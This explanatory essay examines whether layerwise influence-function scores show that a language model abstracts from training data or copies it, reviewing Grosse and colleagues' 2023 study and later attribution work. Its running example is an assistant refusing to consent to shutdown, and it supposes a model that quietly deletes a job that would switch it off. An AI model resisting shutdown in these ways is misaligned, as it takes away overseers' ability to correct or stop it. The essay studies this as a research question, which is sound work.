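# Does the layer at which training data influences a behaviour show whether the model abstracts or copies?

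## What does it mean for a behaviour's training sources to sit at a certain depth?

Training data attribution methods score training examples by how much they contributed to a model's behaviour, such as one answer from a language model. Some methods also divide each text's score among the model's layers, the successive stages of computation between input and output. A layer's depth is its position in that sequence. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) did this for models of up to 52 billion parameters. Texts that contributed through the middle third of the layers tended to resemble the answer in theme, while texts that contributed through the lower (first) and upper (last) thirds tended to share its words.

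Depth alone may not show whether a model came by a behaviour by abstracting from its training texts or by copying them. One of the study's examples shows why that would be worth knowing. A person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to a shutdown. The assistant refuses and says it would prefer to go on existing and learning. A model could produce those same words by reciting a science-fiction novel, or because something inside it steers its choices towards staying switched on.

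### How a transformer computes and learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software generates an answer by repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the sequence and running the model again.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and many interpretability researchers describe them in terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts the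 final total into probabilities for the next token.

A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions in the text. For example, at the end of the question about consent, it can bring in the fact that the experiment is over, which was stated two sentences earlier. The MLP then works on each position separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) associates MLPs with transforming information and retrieving facts.

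A model's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Each layer only adds to the running vector, so layer 5's contribution is still there at layer 60 unless a layer in between has cancelled it. This causes much of the trouble with claims about depth.

Activations change with every input, but the weights, which fix what each layer computes, change only in training. Training measures the model's error with a loss. For each token of a training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. This is about 0.7 for a probability of 1 in 2 and about 4.6 for 1 in 100. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody chooses which layer will learn from a given paragraph.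 Each paragraph yields a gradient for all the layers at once, larger in some than in others.

Developers first train a model in this way on an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen dataset or on human judgements of its answers, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant. The assistant that refused the shutdown had been fine-tuned, but Grosse and colleagues computed influence on pretrained models. Their lists therefore contain candidates for what pretraining contributed to the refusal, but not for what fine-tuning contributed.

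### What attribution to a layer measures

The most direct way to look for a source is to search the training data for matching strings. Barez and colleagues describe OLMoTrace, a tool that finds the longest word-for-word matches between a model's output and trillions of tokens of training text. String search is good at finding quotations, but it will miss a source if the model has taken an idea from it and none of its wording.

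The other approach is to estimate how the model would have behaved if it had been trained on different data. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines a text's influence as how much the behaviour changes when the text is given more or less weight in training. One could measure this by retraining the model without the text, but that takes a full training run for each text. Influence functions estimate the effect from gradients instead. Roughly, a text scores high if changing the weights to make the model better at predicting that text would also make the model more likely to give the answer in question. Researchers use the term "query" for the prompt and answer whose sources they are looking for.

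A high influence score does not guarantee that a training example has the property being studied. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on small models. They removed sentences with a chosen property, such as a particular grammatical construction, from the training data and trained a second model on the rest, to check that the first model had learned the property from those sentences. Then they tested whether influence scores identified the sentences. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average, but some lacked the property. Those examples may have scored highly because of something else they shared with the query.

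Layerwise influence is the part of a text's score that comes from the weights of one layer. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that slightly more training on a certain short story would raise the log-probability of the assistant's refusal by 0.010, and that the changes to the lower layers account for 0.002 of this, those to the middle layers for 0.007 and those to the upper layers for 0.001. Then most of the story's influence lies in the middle layers. (The parts can also be negative, where the change to one layer would make the refusal less likely.)

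"The source lies in the middle layers" means that training on the story would change those layers' weights in a way that changes this answer. The phrase is rather misleading, because the layers need not contain a copy of the story, and the model need never have seen it. Grosse and colleagues computed scores for sentences they had made up about the first president of a fictional republic. Several scored high for a matching query, although no layer could have contained them because they were not in the training data. Even so, the same paper presents its layerwise scores as insight into "where knowledge is stored in the network".

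### Three questions about a layer

People who say that a behaviour "lives" at some depth may have any of three questions in mind.

1. Where does training on a text act on the weights? Layerwise influence is an attempt to answer this.
2. What do the activations at a layer encode? Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read some property from the activations at one layer.
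3. Which layers produce the output? To find out, somebody has to make a causal intervention, for instance by removing a layer's contribution and seeing whether the answer changes.

The answers can differ. Suppose a probe at layer 50 can detect, from the running vector, that the user is about to switch the assistant off. The model may have computed this at layer 12, and every later layer may just pass it along. It may also be that no layer after 50 uses the information, in which case the probe has detected something that is present in the activations but plays no part in the refusal. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probes as correlational evidence unless an intervention supports them.

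In the layer-skipping experiments of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), the first half of the layers appeared to gather and combine information, while the second half mostly refined the next-token probabilities using what was already in the running vector. If that holds for the shutdown answer, an upper layer could affect the choice between "I do not consent" and "I'd rather not" even if it played no part in making the answer a refusal.

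Influence on the weights need not match importance for the output either. A layer that handles basic grammar may be indispensable to the refusal, yet a story about a frightened robot could have almost no influence through that layer, because more training on the story would barely change the relevant weights. And a layer where the story has a great deal of influence may be only one of several routes to the same answer. Barez and colleagues make the related point that locating a mechanism and confirming it by intervention does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour.

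### From copying to a goal

"Abstracts or copies" is too coarse a choice for the shutdown example. At least four things could lie behind the assistant's refusal.

The simplest is **verbatim memorisation**, the reproduction of a training passage word for word. For example, a model might say "I do not consent to being shut down" because a robot in a novel says exactly that. The usual test, which *FictionalQA* (2025) also uses, is to give the model the beginning of a training passage and see whether it generates the exact ending. This test is less reliable for short passages, because a capable model can often guess them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran it on Wikipedia text with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The model reproduced ten-token endings it had never seen about 24 per cent as often as endings from its training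 data. They conclude that a claim of memorisation needs a comparison with similar text from outside the training data. The robot's sentence is about as short as those endings, so finding it in the corpus would prove little about whether the model had memorised it.

**Recombination of phrases** is copying in smaller pieces. The model joins "continue existing" from one text to "I do not consent" from another, regardless of what either text was about. Its sign is surface overlap, meaning words or phrases that the training text and the query share, whatever their meaning. A lack of overlap is harder to interpret, because a model can rely heavily on one text without repeating any of its phrases. *FictionalQA* separates verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, where a model repeats the content of a text in entirely different words, and finds that models very often learn facts without memorising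 any document that contains them.

In **abstract imitation**, the model follows a pattern that training texts describe, such as how a type of character acts, without copying their words. In many stories, for example, artificial minds plead for their lives when someone tries to switch them off. A model that has learned this pattern could apply it to a conversation about an experiment that appears in none of the stories, even in a language in which it has read none of them.

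A **generalised goal** is an internal objective that guides the choice of actions across situations, including ones unlike the training texts. If the refusal came from an objective such as continuing to run, that objective should also lead to other actions in situations where no story supplies a script. For example, if the same assistant were asked to tidy a company's scheduled jobs, one of which would switch the assistant off, it might quietly leave out or delete that job without any dramatic speech.

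Grosse and colleagues describe a similar range, from stitching together surface forms to sophisticated planning to achieve the objectives of the character the model is playing. They thought such planning rather implausible for the models of 2023. A model could also plan well on behalf of a character it is only imitating, so evidence of planning would not by itself show whose objective the plan serves.

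If the refusal is a recited passage, deleting that passage and its near-copies from the training data should remove it. If the model is imitating an abstract pattern, deleting them would achieve little because thousands of other stories contain the same pattern, though a developer might still give the assistant a different character to imitate. A generalised goal would be the most worrying of the four possibilities, because a developer could train the model to stop giving the speech without removing the goal.

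### The two inferences

Getting from a layerwise score to a conclusion about goals takes two steps.

The first inference is that if training texts influence an answer mainly through the middle layers, the model has generalised from their themes rather than copied their wording. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language account of the influence study, gives the reasoning. If a model spliced together training passages, the most influential texts should express the same thought as the answer in nearly identical words. If they resemble the answer only in theme, that would suggest the model has acquired higher-level concepts. Anthropic adds that the bottom and top layers capture detailed wording, while the middle layers generalise at the level of theme. The inference holds only if this tendency applies to the particular answer under study, and if the likeness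 in theme that a human reader notices corresponds to something the model uses.

The second inference is that if the assistant's refusal is abstract rather than copied from training text, it comes from an objective of the model's own and not from imitation. Grosse and colleagues do not argue this, but it is an easy step to take because "it isn't just parroting" sounds so close to "it means it". Since imitation can be abstract too, the inference needs some further sign that a goal would leave and imitation would not, and that sign would have to be visible in the depth at which training texts influence the behaviour.

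## How is the influence of a training text divided among layers?

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s for far simpler models. Large language models violate several assumptions behind the original formula, so researchers have to use approximations. One of these treats the layers as independent of each other, which also lets researchers split a text's influence score by layer.

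### From one extra copy of a text to a score

Write $\theta$ for the full list of a model's weights, $L(z,\theta)$ for its loss on a text $z$, and $J(\theta)$ for the average loss over all $N$ training texts. In the classical setting, training finds the weights that minimise $J$. Now give one text, $z_m$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta)$$

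Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ amounts to adding one more copy of the text to the training data. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every value of $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon))=0.$$

The extra text pulls on the weights, and they move until the rest of the training data pulls back equally hard. Differentiating this equation at $\epsilon = 0$ gives the rate at which they move:

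$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse is like dividing by curvature. If the gradient of a text's loss has size 0.1 in a direction where the curvature is 10, the weights move by 0.01 per unit of $\epsilon$, compared with 0.2 if the curvature is 0.5. A text therefore has little effect in directions where moving the weights would sharply increase the loss on the other training data.

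The last step goes from the weights to the answer. Let $q$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the query's answer, and $r$ the gradient of the log-probability of the training text. Since the loss is a negative log-probability, the minus sign disappears, and the chain rule gives

$$\text{influence}=q^\top H^{-1}r.$$

The product $H^{-1}r$ is the change in the weights that the text would cause. Its inner product with $q$ (the sum of the products of matching entries) is the resulting rise in the answer's log-probability. A score of 1 would mean that one extra copy of the text multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted the highest scores for eight queries, and among these, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. They concluded that the model had learned such answers from many texts together.

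### What the score approximates

The formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights. For a large network, many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before reaching any minimum. The curvature can then be zero or negative in some directions, and the inverse may not exist. Barez and colleagues report that the original form performs poorly in practice. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) presents a method that does not use the Hessian. Grosse and colleagues instead replace $H$ with $G+\lambda I$, the damped Gauss-Newton matrix.

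The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs, but treats those outputs as linear in the weights. This rules out negative curvature. The damping term $\lambda I$ adds a small positive curvature in every direction, so no direction has zero curvature.

This substitution changes what the score means. *Steering by Influence* (2026) puts the point sharply: the damped score is the exact influence for a different object. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, named that object the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the weights at which training actually stopped. The PBRF is the solution of

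$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

The term $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, penalises any change in the model's predictions on training text $i$. It acts like a training loss whose targets are the finished model's own predictions instead of the true next tokens. The middle term rewards a better fit to $z_m$, and the last term penalises large changes to the weights. Together, they adjust the finished model to fit $z_m$ slightly better while otherwise changing its predictions and weights as little as possible.

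This differs greatly from retraining the model without the text. Bae and colleagues removed single training examples from the data for small networks and compared the actual change in test loss with the influence estimate. For a simple network that classified handwritten digits, the estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with further training from the finished weights, and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the figures were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Most of the mismatch with retraining arose because the estimates approximate a different quantity, and little of it came from numerical error.

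The effect of deleting one training example can be smaller than the random variation between two training runs, which makes it hard to predict. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, computed these products more accurately than usual and tested the resulting influence scores on a standard benchmark. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes of retraining was around 0.5 in many settings, and often rose to 0.6 when they averaged over several trained models. So the scores help predict the results of retraining, at least in small models, but leave a lot unexplained.

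The PBRF can miss the texts that led a model to form an abstraction. Suppose that robot stories early in pretraining led a model to form a general concept of a machine that fears being switched off, and that thousands of later texts now maintain it. The PBRF starts from the finished model, where the concept already exists, so a story that was decisive in forming it could score close to zero. Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a global rearrangement of the model's representations, and learning an abstraction may be such an event.

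### How treating layers as independent splits the score

$G$ has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 52 billion weights, that makes nearly $3\times10^{21}$ entries, so the matrix is too large to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues therefore use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which simplifies $G$ in three steps.

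1. Discard every entry that links weights in different layers. (Strictly, the cut is between weight matrices, and a layer's MLP has two.) What remains is a series of separate blocks along the diagonal.
2. Assume that, within a block, the inputs to the layer are statistically independent of the error signals that training sends back to it. The block then factors into two much smaller matrices, $A$ for the inputs and $S$ for the error signals.
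3. Correct the curvature along each direction of the factored block, using the size that gradients actually have in that direction.

Inverting the separate blocks one at a time gives a sum with one term per layer:

$$\text{influence}\approx\sum_{\ell}q_\ell^\top(\hat G_\ell+\lambda_\ell I)^{-1}r_\ell$$

Each term is the text's layerwise influence at layer $\ell$. It depends only on that layer's gradients and that layer's curvature.

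The drawback is that the sum leaves out interactions between layers, which can matter a lot. Consider a toy model with one lower weight and one upper weight, each with a curvature of 1, and an entry of 0.5 in the curvature matrix linking them. A training text pulls on the lower weight with strength 1 and does not pull on the upper weight, while the answer's log-probability rises equally with both. Without the link, the lower weight moves by 1 and the upper weight stays put, so the influence is 1 + 0 = 1. With the link, the lower weight moves by 1.33 and the upper weight by −0.67, because moving the upper weight back undoes some of the damage to predictions on other texts. The total influence falls to about 0.67, and the upper layer contributes −0.67 to it even though the text never pulled on that layer.

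*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy influence estimates lose when the links between layers are discarded. It used tiny networks that classified images of digits and compared the estimates with about 5,000 retrainings per setting. Discarding the links accounted for 9 per cent of the fall in accuracy between the exact Hessian and K-FAC (EK-FAC without the third step) in networks with one layer, 25 per cent with four layers and 26 per cent with eight. When the eight-layer network was trained ten times longer, the figure was 47 per cent. These percentages cannot safely be applied to a transformer. The paper cites theoretical work in which the links become relatively weaker as the number of possible outputs grows, so discarding them would matter less in language models, which have huge vocabularies. However, that work covers only linear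 models and networks with a single hidden layer.

### Input similarity times error similarity

If we ignore curvature, a layer's term is just the inner product of two gradients, which makes it easiest to see why the most influential texts differ between layers.

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $a$ into an output $s=Wa$. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies entry $j$ of the input and adds the result to entry $i$ of the output. Training computes an error signal $\delta$, whose entries measure how much the log-probability of the correct next token would rise if the corresponding entry of $s$ rose slightly. The gradient for $W_{ij}$ is therefore $\delta_i a_j$, and the gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product $\delta a^\top$. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) uses this to read gradients as combinations of a layer's inputs and its error signals.

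Now take a token in the training text, with input $a$ and error signal $\delta$, and a token in the query, with $a'$ and $\delta'$. The inner product of their gradients is

$$\sum_{i,j}\delta_i a_j\,\delta'_i a'_j=(\delta\cdot\delta')\,(a\cdot a').$$

With curvature ignored, then, the influence between two tokens at a layer is input similarity times error similarity. The layer must receive similar inputs at both tokens, and training must call for similar changes to its outputs. If either similarity is zero, the layer transmits no influence between them. Researchers also use the identity to save computing time, since it spares them from ever writing out a full gradient: *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) calls it the "ghost dot-product", and *AlphaToken* (2026) applies it token by token. (Similarity here means the inner product, so longer vectors count for more and the value can be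 negative.)

A text contains many tokens, and its gradient is the sum of theirs. The influence between two texts at a layer is therefore a sum over all pairs of positions:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{u}(\delta_t\cdot\delta'_u)\,(a_t\cdot a'_u)$$

Grosse and colleagues used 512-token training passages, so a 60-token answer gives about 30,000 pairs of training and answer tokens. The context and the next word must both be similar within the same pair. If a passage has a similar context in its opening lines but a similar next word only in its last paragraph, these partial matches add nothing to its influence. This fits their finding that a training text has significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt come before phrases related to the completion.

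However, a high score at one token may reflect the influence of the whole sentence. The activation at a comma, for example, can hold information from everything before it, and the error signal there also depends on later tokens.

Restoring the curvature changes how one measures similarity. If a block of $G$ factors exactly into $A$ and $S$, and there is no damping, the influence between two tokens becomes

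$$(\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta')\,(a^\top A^{-1}a').$$

This is still a product of two similarities, but each now gives less weight to whatever is common across the training data. Sharing an unusual pattern therefore counts for more than sharing the word "the", much as a search engine gives extra weight to rare words. With damping and the eigenvalue correction, the score no longer factorises exactly, because each combination of an input direction and an error direction has its own divisor. The product of similarities therefore only approximates the EK-FAC score.

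The correction for curvature also makes a substantial difference. Grosse and colleagues ranked texts for an 810-million-parameter model with the correction, using EK-FAC, and without it, using the plain gradient product. The top texts under EK-FAC clearly shared tokens with the query, while those under the plain gradient product had no noticeable relationship to it.

### Shared words at both ends of the network

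In the lowest layers, the input at a position is still mostly the token's embedding, the vector that the model assigns to that token regardless of context. Two occurrences of "consent" therefore have similar inputs, while "consent" and "battery" may not. The embedding table is the extreme case. Yeh, Taly and colleagues point out in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) that its gradient is non-zero only for tokens that occur in the text, so two texts with no token in common have no influence on each other through it.

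Gradients in a lower layer can still reflect a text's meaning, because the error signal reaches that layer through all the layers above it. Yeh and colleagues found that gradients at the embeddings carry higher-level information for this reason. Even at the embeddings, a text about consent to surgery and a text about consent to a shutdown can differ in influence, although both contain the word "consent".

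At the output, the error signal has one entry for every token in the vocabulary: $1-p$ for the correct next token and $-p$ for each of the others, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. If two positions share a correct token and the model gave it a probability of 0.1 at both, each has an entry of 0.9 for that token, and the product is 0.81. Positions with different correct tokens usually have no large entry in common. *ResRL* (2026) proves that the same factorisation holds for this final weight matrix. Katz and colleagues show that the signal passed from there to the layers below is a weighted sum of token embeddings, dominated by the embedding of the correct token. Influence in the upper layers should therefore be greater for texts in which the model had to predict the same tokens as in the query.

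Memorised text has a tiny gradient and, before any correction for curvature, almost no influence. If the model already gives each correct word a probability of 0.99, the largest entry in the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits has a magnitude of only 0.01.

In the middle layers, the inputs already contain a good deal of context, and the error signals have passed back through many later computations. Two texts can match on both inputs and error signals without sharing a word. They might match because they share a theme, but this doesn't follow from the algebra. They could equally match because both are dialogues or both are in French.

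The residual stream also makes the differences between layers less sharp, because it carries a token's embedding up through the model and, during training, carries the error signal from the output back down to every layer. Katz and colleagues looked at the gradient for teaching GPT-2 to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris". When they translated the error signals back into vocabulary, they found "Paris" at most layers, along with related words such as "Macron". We should therefore expect the emphasis to shift gradually from words to meanings with depth, rather than switch at a particular layer.

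### A share of influence is not a ranking

In this example, the query is the assistant's refusal to be shut down, and there are two invented training texts. Text A is a medical form that contains "I do not consent to being". Text B is a story in which a robot begs its crew not to switch it off, in words quite different from the assistant's. For simplicity, we treat each third of the model as one layer and each text as one token.

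| Layers | Text A: input × error | Influence of A | Text B: input × error | Influence of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Middle | 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Upper | 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 0.68 | | 0.50 |

For the same answer from the same model, the form ranks first when influence is measured across the whole network, but the story ranks first by a factor of ten when only the middle layers are measured. A researcher who saw only the whole-network ranking might conclude that the model copies phrases, while the middle-layer ranking alone might suggest that the model has grasped a theme.

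Each text's influence can also be expressed as shares across the layers. The middle layers account for 84 per cent of the story's influence and 6 per cent of the form's. Here the shares give the same order as the middle-layer ranking, but the two orders can differ. A text C with influences of 1.00, 0.60 and 1.40 in the lower, middle and upper layers would top the middle-layer ranking because its total is so large, although only 20 per cent of its influence lies there. A text with a score of 0.01 in the middle layers and zero elsewhere would have all its influence there, but that influence would be very small.

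A ranking restricted to certain layers shows which training texts have the most influence through those layers. The same texts may have more influence through other layers, and other texts may have more influence on the answer overall.

Negative terms make shares even harder to interpret. Text D is a story in which a robot cheerfully agrees to be switched off. Its wording gives it an influence of +0.50 in the lower layers and +0.05 in the upper layers. In the middle layers its influence is −0.45, because the situation resembles the query but training calls for the opposite response, so the inputs match and the error signals point in opposite directions. The total is only 0.10, of which the lower, middle and upper layers contribute 500, −450 and 50 per cent. These percentages are arithmetically correct but not useful. The low total also hides how much D contributes through the middle layers,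 where its effect is larger in absolute size than that of the story about the frightened robot.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, describe this cancellation between layers and the opposite problem, in which one layer's very large scores dominate the total. As alternatives, they rank the training examples within each layer and add up the ranks, or count votes from each layer. Both methods limit how far one layer can outweigh the rest, but they discard the size of the differences between scores.

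### Weights and training steps that the score leaves out

Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for the MLP weights and held attention, embeddings and normalisation fixed. They chose the MLPs because these contain most of a transformer's weights and because earlier work had located factual knowledge there. "Middle-layer influence" in their results therefore means influence through the middle layers' MLPs. If a story taught the model to attend from "do you consent?" to the earlier mention of a shutdown, much of that learning might be in the attention weights, and the influence computed for each layer would exclude it.

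The amount of damping also affects the division. Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. Using a single value for all layers, with the same model and training text, would reduce the share of influence in layers with low curvature, so small differences between layers' shares are weak evidence.

The formula also leaves out the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into training steps. Most modern models train with Adam or a similar optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight according to the history of that weight's gradients. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, trained the same architecture on the same data with Adam and with plain gradient descent, and estimated each example's contribution by repeatedly retraining on random subsets. The two sets of contributions had a correlation of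 0.06. These contributions cover a whole training run, which the PBRF does not try to capture, so the correlation is not an error rate for influence functions. But it does show that a text's contribution to training can depend on the optimiser. Because Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, the layers through which the text contributes could also depend on the optimiser.

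## What have layer-by-layer studies of influence found?

Most of the evidence from influence scores that middle layers learn the abstract part of a text comes from a few pages of a 2023 paper by Grosse and colleagues. They scored training passages for four transformers, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and most of their layer-by-layer results are for the largest. For most experiments they scanned at least 10 million passages, only a fraction of the pretraining data. All the scores cover only the MLP weights.

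### Where influence falls for different queries

Grosse and colleagues found that, averaged over many queries, influence was spread almost evenly across the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model. They divided the layers into nine blocks and measured each block's share of the influence, using the 500 most influential passages for each of 50 randomly chosen queries. Many earlier studies scored only the last layer to save computing time, and on these figures they missed most of the influence.

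For single queries, influence was spread much less evenly across the layers. Plots of the 50 most influential passages per query showed more influence in the upper layers for simple facts, such as completing "Water is composed of" with "hydrogen and oxygen". The same was true of famous quotations, such as the line about happy and unhappy families that opens *Anna Karenina*.

Influence was concentrated in the middle layers for a word problem about how many clips someone sold in April and May, a binary search program with meaningless variable names, and a translation from English into Mandarin. For role-play queries, in which an assistant talks like a misaligned AI, influence also tended toward the middle layers, with some at both ends of the network.

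The pattern was less clear in the 810-million-parameter model. Influence on facts and quotations again tended to fall in the upper layers, and influence on translation and most of the role-play queries in the middle layers. Arithmetic and code had no clear pattern, which the authors attribute to the small model's weaker grasp of those subjects. That explanation is plausible, but the result for arithmetic and code still appears in only one of the two models whose distributions they plotted.

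The quotations are the closest thing here to a test with a known answer, since a model that completes Tolstoy's sentence has almost certainly memorised it. The top 100 passages for such queries all contained near-identical text, so the method does find copies when they exist. But the scores could be tiny. The top passage scored 0.009 for the Tolstoy line, compared with 0.452 for part of the Gettysburg Address. Well-memorised text has a tiny gradient, so the influence on a well-known quotation can be very small overall even when it skews towards the upper layers.

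Grosse and colleagues say that their layer-restricted rankings fit earlier work that places factual knowledge in the middle layers, but influence for their simple factual queries leaned towards the upper layers. A possible explanation, which the paper does not test, is that the answers to these queries are only a few words long, so much of what training can still improve is how well the model predicts those particular words, and the upper layers are most directly involved in that.

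### What comes top in each third

The claim about abstraction comes from a different experiment. For each query, the researchers took the 10,000 passages with the most influence across the whole network and ranked them three more times, using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. They printed the top passage from each of these rankings for two queries.

In the "superintelligent" query, a person asks an assistant about its goals, and the assistant answers that it wants to become super intelligent and acquire resources "in order to survive and thrive". In the "inflation" query, the prompt is "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion is "the Consumer Price Index".

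| Layers used | Top passage for "superintelligent" | Top passage for "inflation" |
|---|---|---|
| Lower third | Futurist writing about fake video, state surveillance and an AI that turns on the regime it serves | A report on the US Consumer Price Index for July 2018 |
| Middle third | An article on why a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable its own off switch | A guide to economic indicators, such as the trade deficit and consumer confidence |
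| Upper third | A management text about companies that innovate fast enough to "survive and thrive" | An explanation of how India measures retail inflation with its Consumer Price Index |

The management text is the most striking of the six. It shares a phrase with the assistant's answer but has nothing to do with AI, while the article about the coffee robot makes much the same point as the answer. The case for the middle layers would be strong if all the examples were this clear.

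The other examples are less clear-cut. The coffee-robot article also uses the words "super intelligent" several times, so it shares wording with the answer as well as a theme. It is also the top result shown for the whole network, so restricting the ranking to the middle layers did not change the top result. The lower-layer passage is partly about an AI seizing power, which is close to the theme of the answer.

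For the inflation query, the lower-layer and upper-layer passages match the query in both wording and subject. Both are about measuring inflation with the Consumer Price Index, which is what the model had to complete. The middle-layer passage mentions a "Home Price Index" but not the Consumer Price Index. It is more abstract in that it concerns economic statistics in general, but a reader looking for the source of the fact would choose either of the other two.

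These examples support only the claim that, when the lower and upper layers are left out, a passage no longer ranks at the top just because it repeats a phrase from the answer. They don't establish that separate layers handle words and meanings, because the lower and upper layers may still respond to theme and the middle layers to words.

### Why word order matters

Grosse and colleagues also use layer depth to explain a finding about word order. When the prompt was "The first President of the United States was" and the completion was "George Washington", the most influential passages all had a phrase like "first President of the United States" followed later by the name. Passages that gave the name first were not among them.

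To check this, they made up facts that could not have been in any model's training data, such as that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and that a substance called gleem is made of hydrogenium and oxium. They then measured how much influence variants of each sentence would have as training texts. Rewording reduced influence only a little as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came after the rest. Without the name, influence fell to almost nothing.

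Reversing the order so that the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", greatly reduced the influence score. Deleting the mention of the presidency from the reversed sentence didn't change the score further, so the remaining influence came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" rather than the fact.

Translation showed the same effect. Most of the top 100 passages for the English-to-Mandarin query had English before Mandarin. The authors report that reversing this order cut influence by at least a factor of ten, though the influence of the passage they print fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, about a factor of four. The Mandarin half alone scored 0.020.

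Their explanation is that a sentence and its reversal train different layers on the same name. When the model processes "The first President of the United States was", it builds increasingly abstract representations from the lowest layer upwards, and the upper layers then have to produce the exact next word, "George". In the reversed sentence, the name enters at the lowest layer, and the upper layers have to produce the words about the presidency. Layers share no weights, so what the lower layers learn about a name in the input does not directly update the upper layers that would have to produce it.

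This account fits the surface overlap in the lower-layer and upper-layer rankings quite well, but it explains much less about what the middle layers do, apart from their greater distance from both ends.

However, the experiments don't really test the explanation, because they compare total scores instead of scores by layer. A simpler explanation doesn't depend on depth. Influence at any layer requires a similar context and a similar next word at the same position. The query has a position where the model has just read about the presidency and must produce the name, but the reversed sentence has no such position. By this reasoning, word order would matter even in a network with one layer.

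The authors add that a model might still learn to generalise across word orders through the nonlinear processes that influence functions miss.

### How much the 2023 design can support

Six passages are weak evidence for a general rule. Grosse and colleagues say that the middle layers "tend" to give the most abstract results, so they presumably looked at more than two queries, but they don't say how many. They judged abstraction by reading the passages, without a numerical measure. A reader who knows which third of the network a passage came from may be more ready to see a common theme in the middle third and a common phrase in the first and last thirds.

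For a different question, they did have outside readers judge the passages. Crowdworkers from Surge AI read the top few passages for seven queries, summarised them and described how each related to its query. The crowdworkers did not know where the passages came from, and they found most of them relevant. But this study compared models of different sizes, so it did not test whether middle layers favour theme more than other layers do.

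The pool of 10,000 passages is a further problem because a passage needed a high score across the whole network to enter it. A passage with strong influence in the middle layers might have been left out if negative influence at the two ends cancelled this, even if the passage would have topped the middle-layer ranking. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the whole-network ranking already favoured passages with a related theme, so the pool was probably rich in them before anyone looked at single layers. Readers cannot tell from the paper how much this selection changed the results.

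The types of query differ in other ways too. The simple facts have completions of a few words, while the role-play answers run to several sentences. Many of the role-play queries are dialogues between a human and an assistant, and the simple facts are plain sentences. A difference in depth between the two groups could come from length or format as well as from abstraction. (The Gettysburg query has a long completion, so length is unlikely to be the whole story.)

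The paper's own results for its smallest model may be the best reason to doubt that the layer shows whether a model abstracts or copies. Influence for most role-play queries was weighted toward the middle layers in that model too, yet the most influential passages for role-play answers were mostly unrelated to them in meaning and shared only words. For the answer refusing to be shut down, all of the top 20 passages shared short strings with the query. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had "grown accustomed to existing under their own authority". For a query about making paperclips, one of the top passages was just the word "paper" repeated.

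So a query's influence can be concentrated in the middle layers even when the influential passages match it mainly in wording. This comparison is loose, because the layer plots average over 50 passages and the authors describe only some of them. Still, it suggests that influence concentrated in the middle layers is not enough to show abstraction, at least in a small model.

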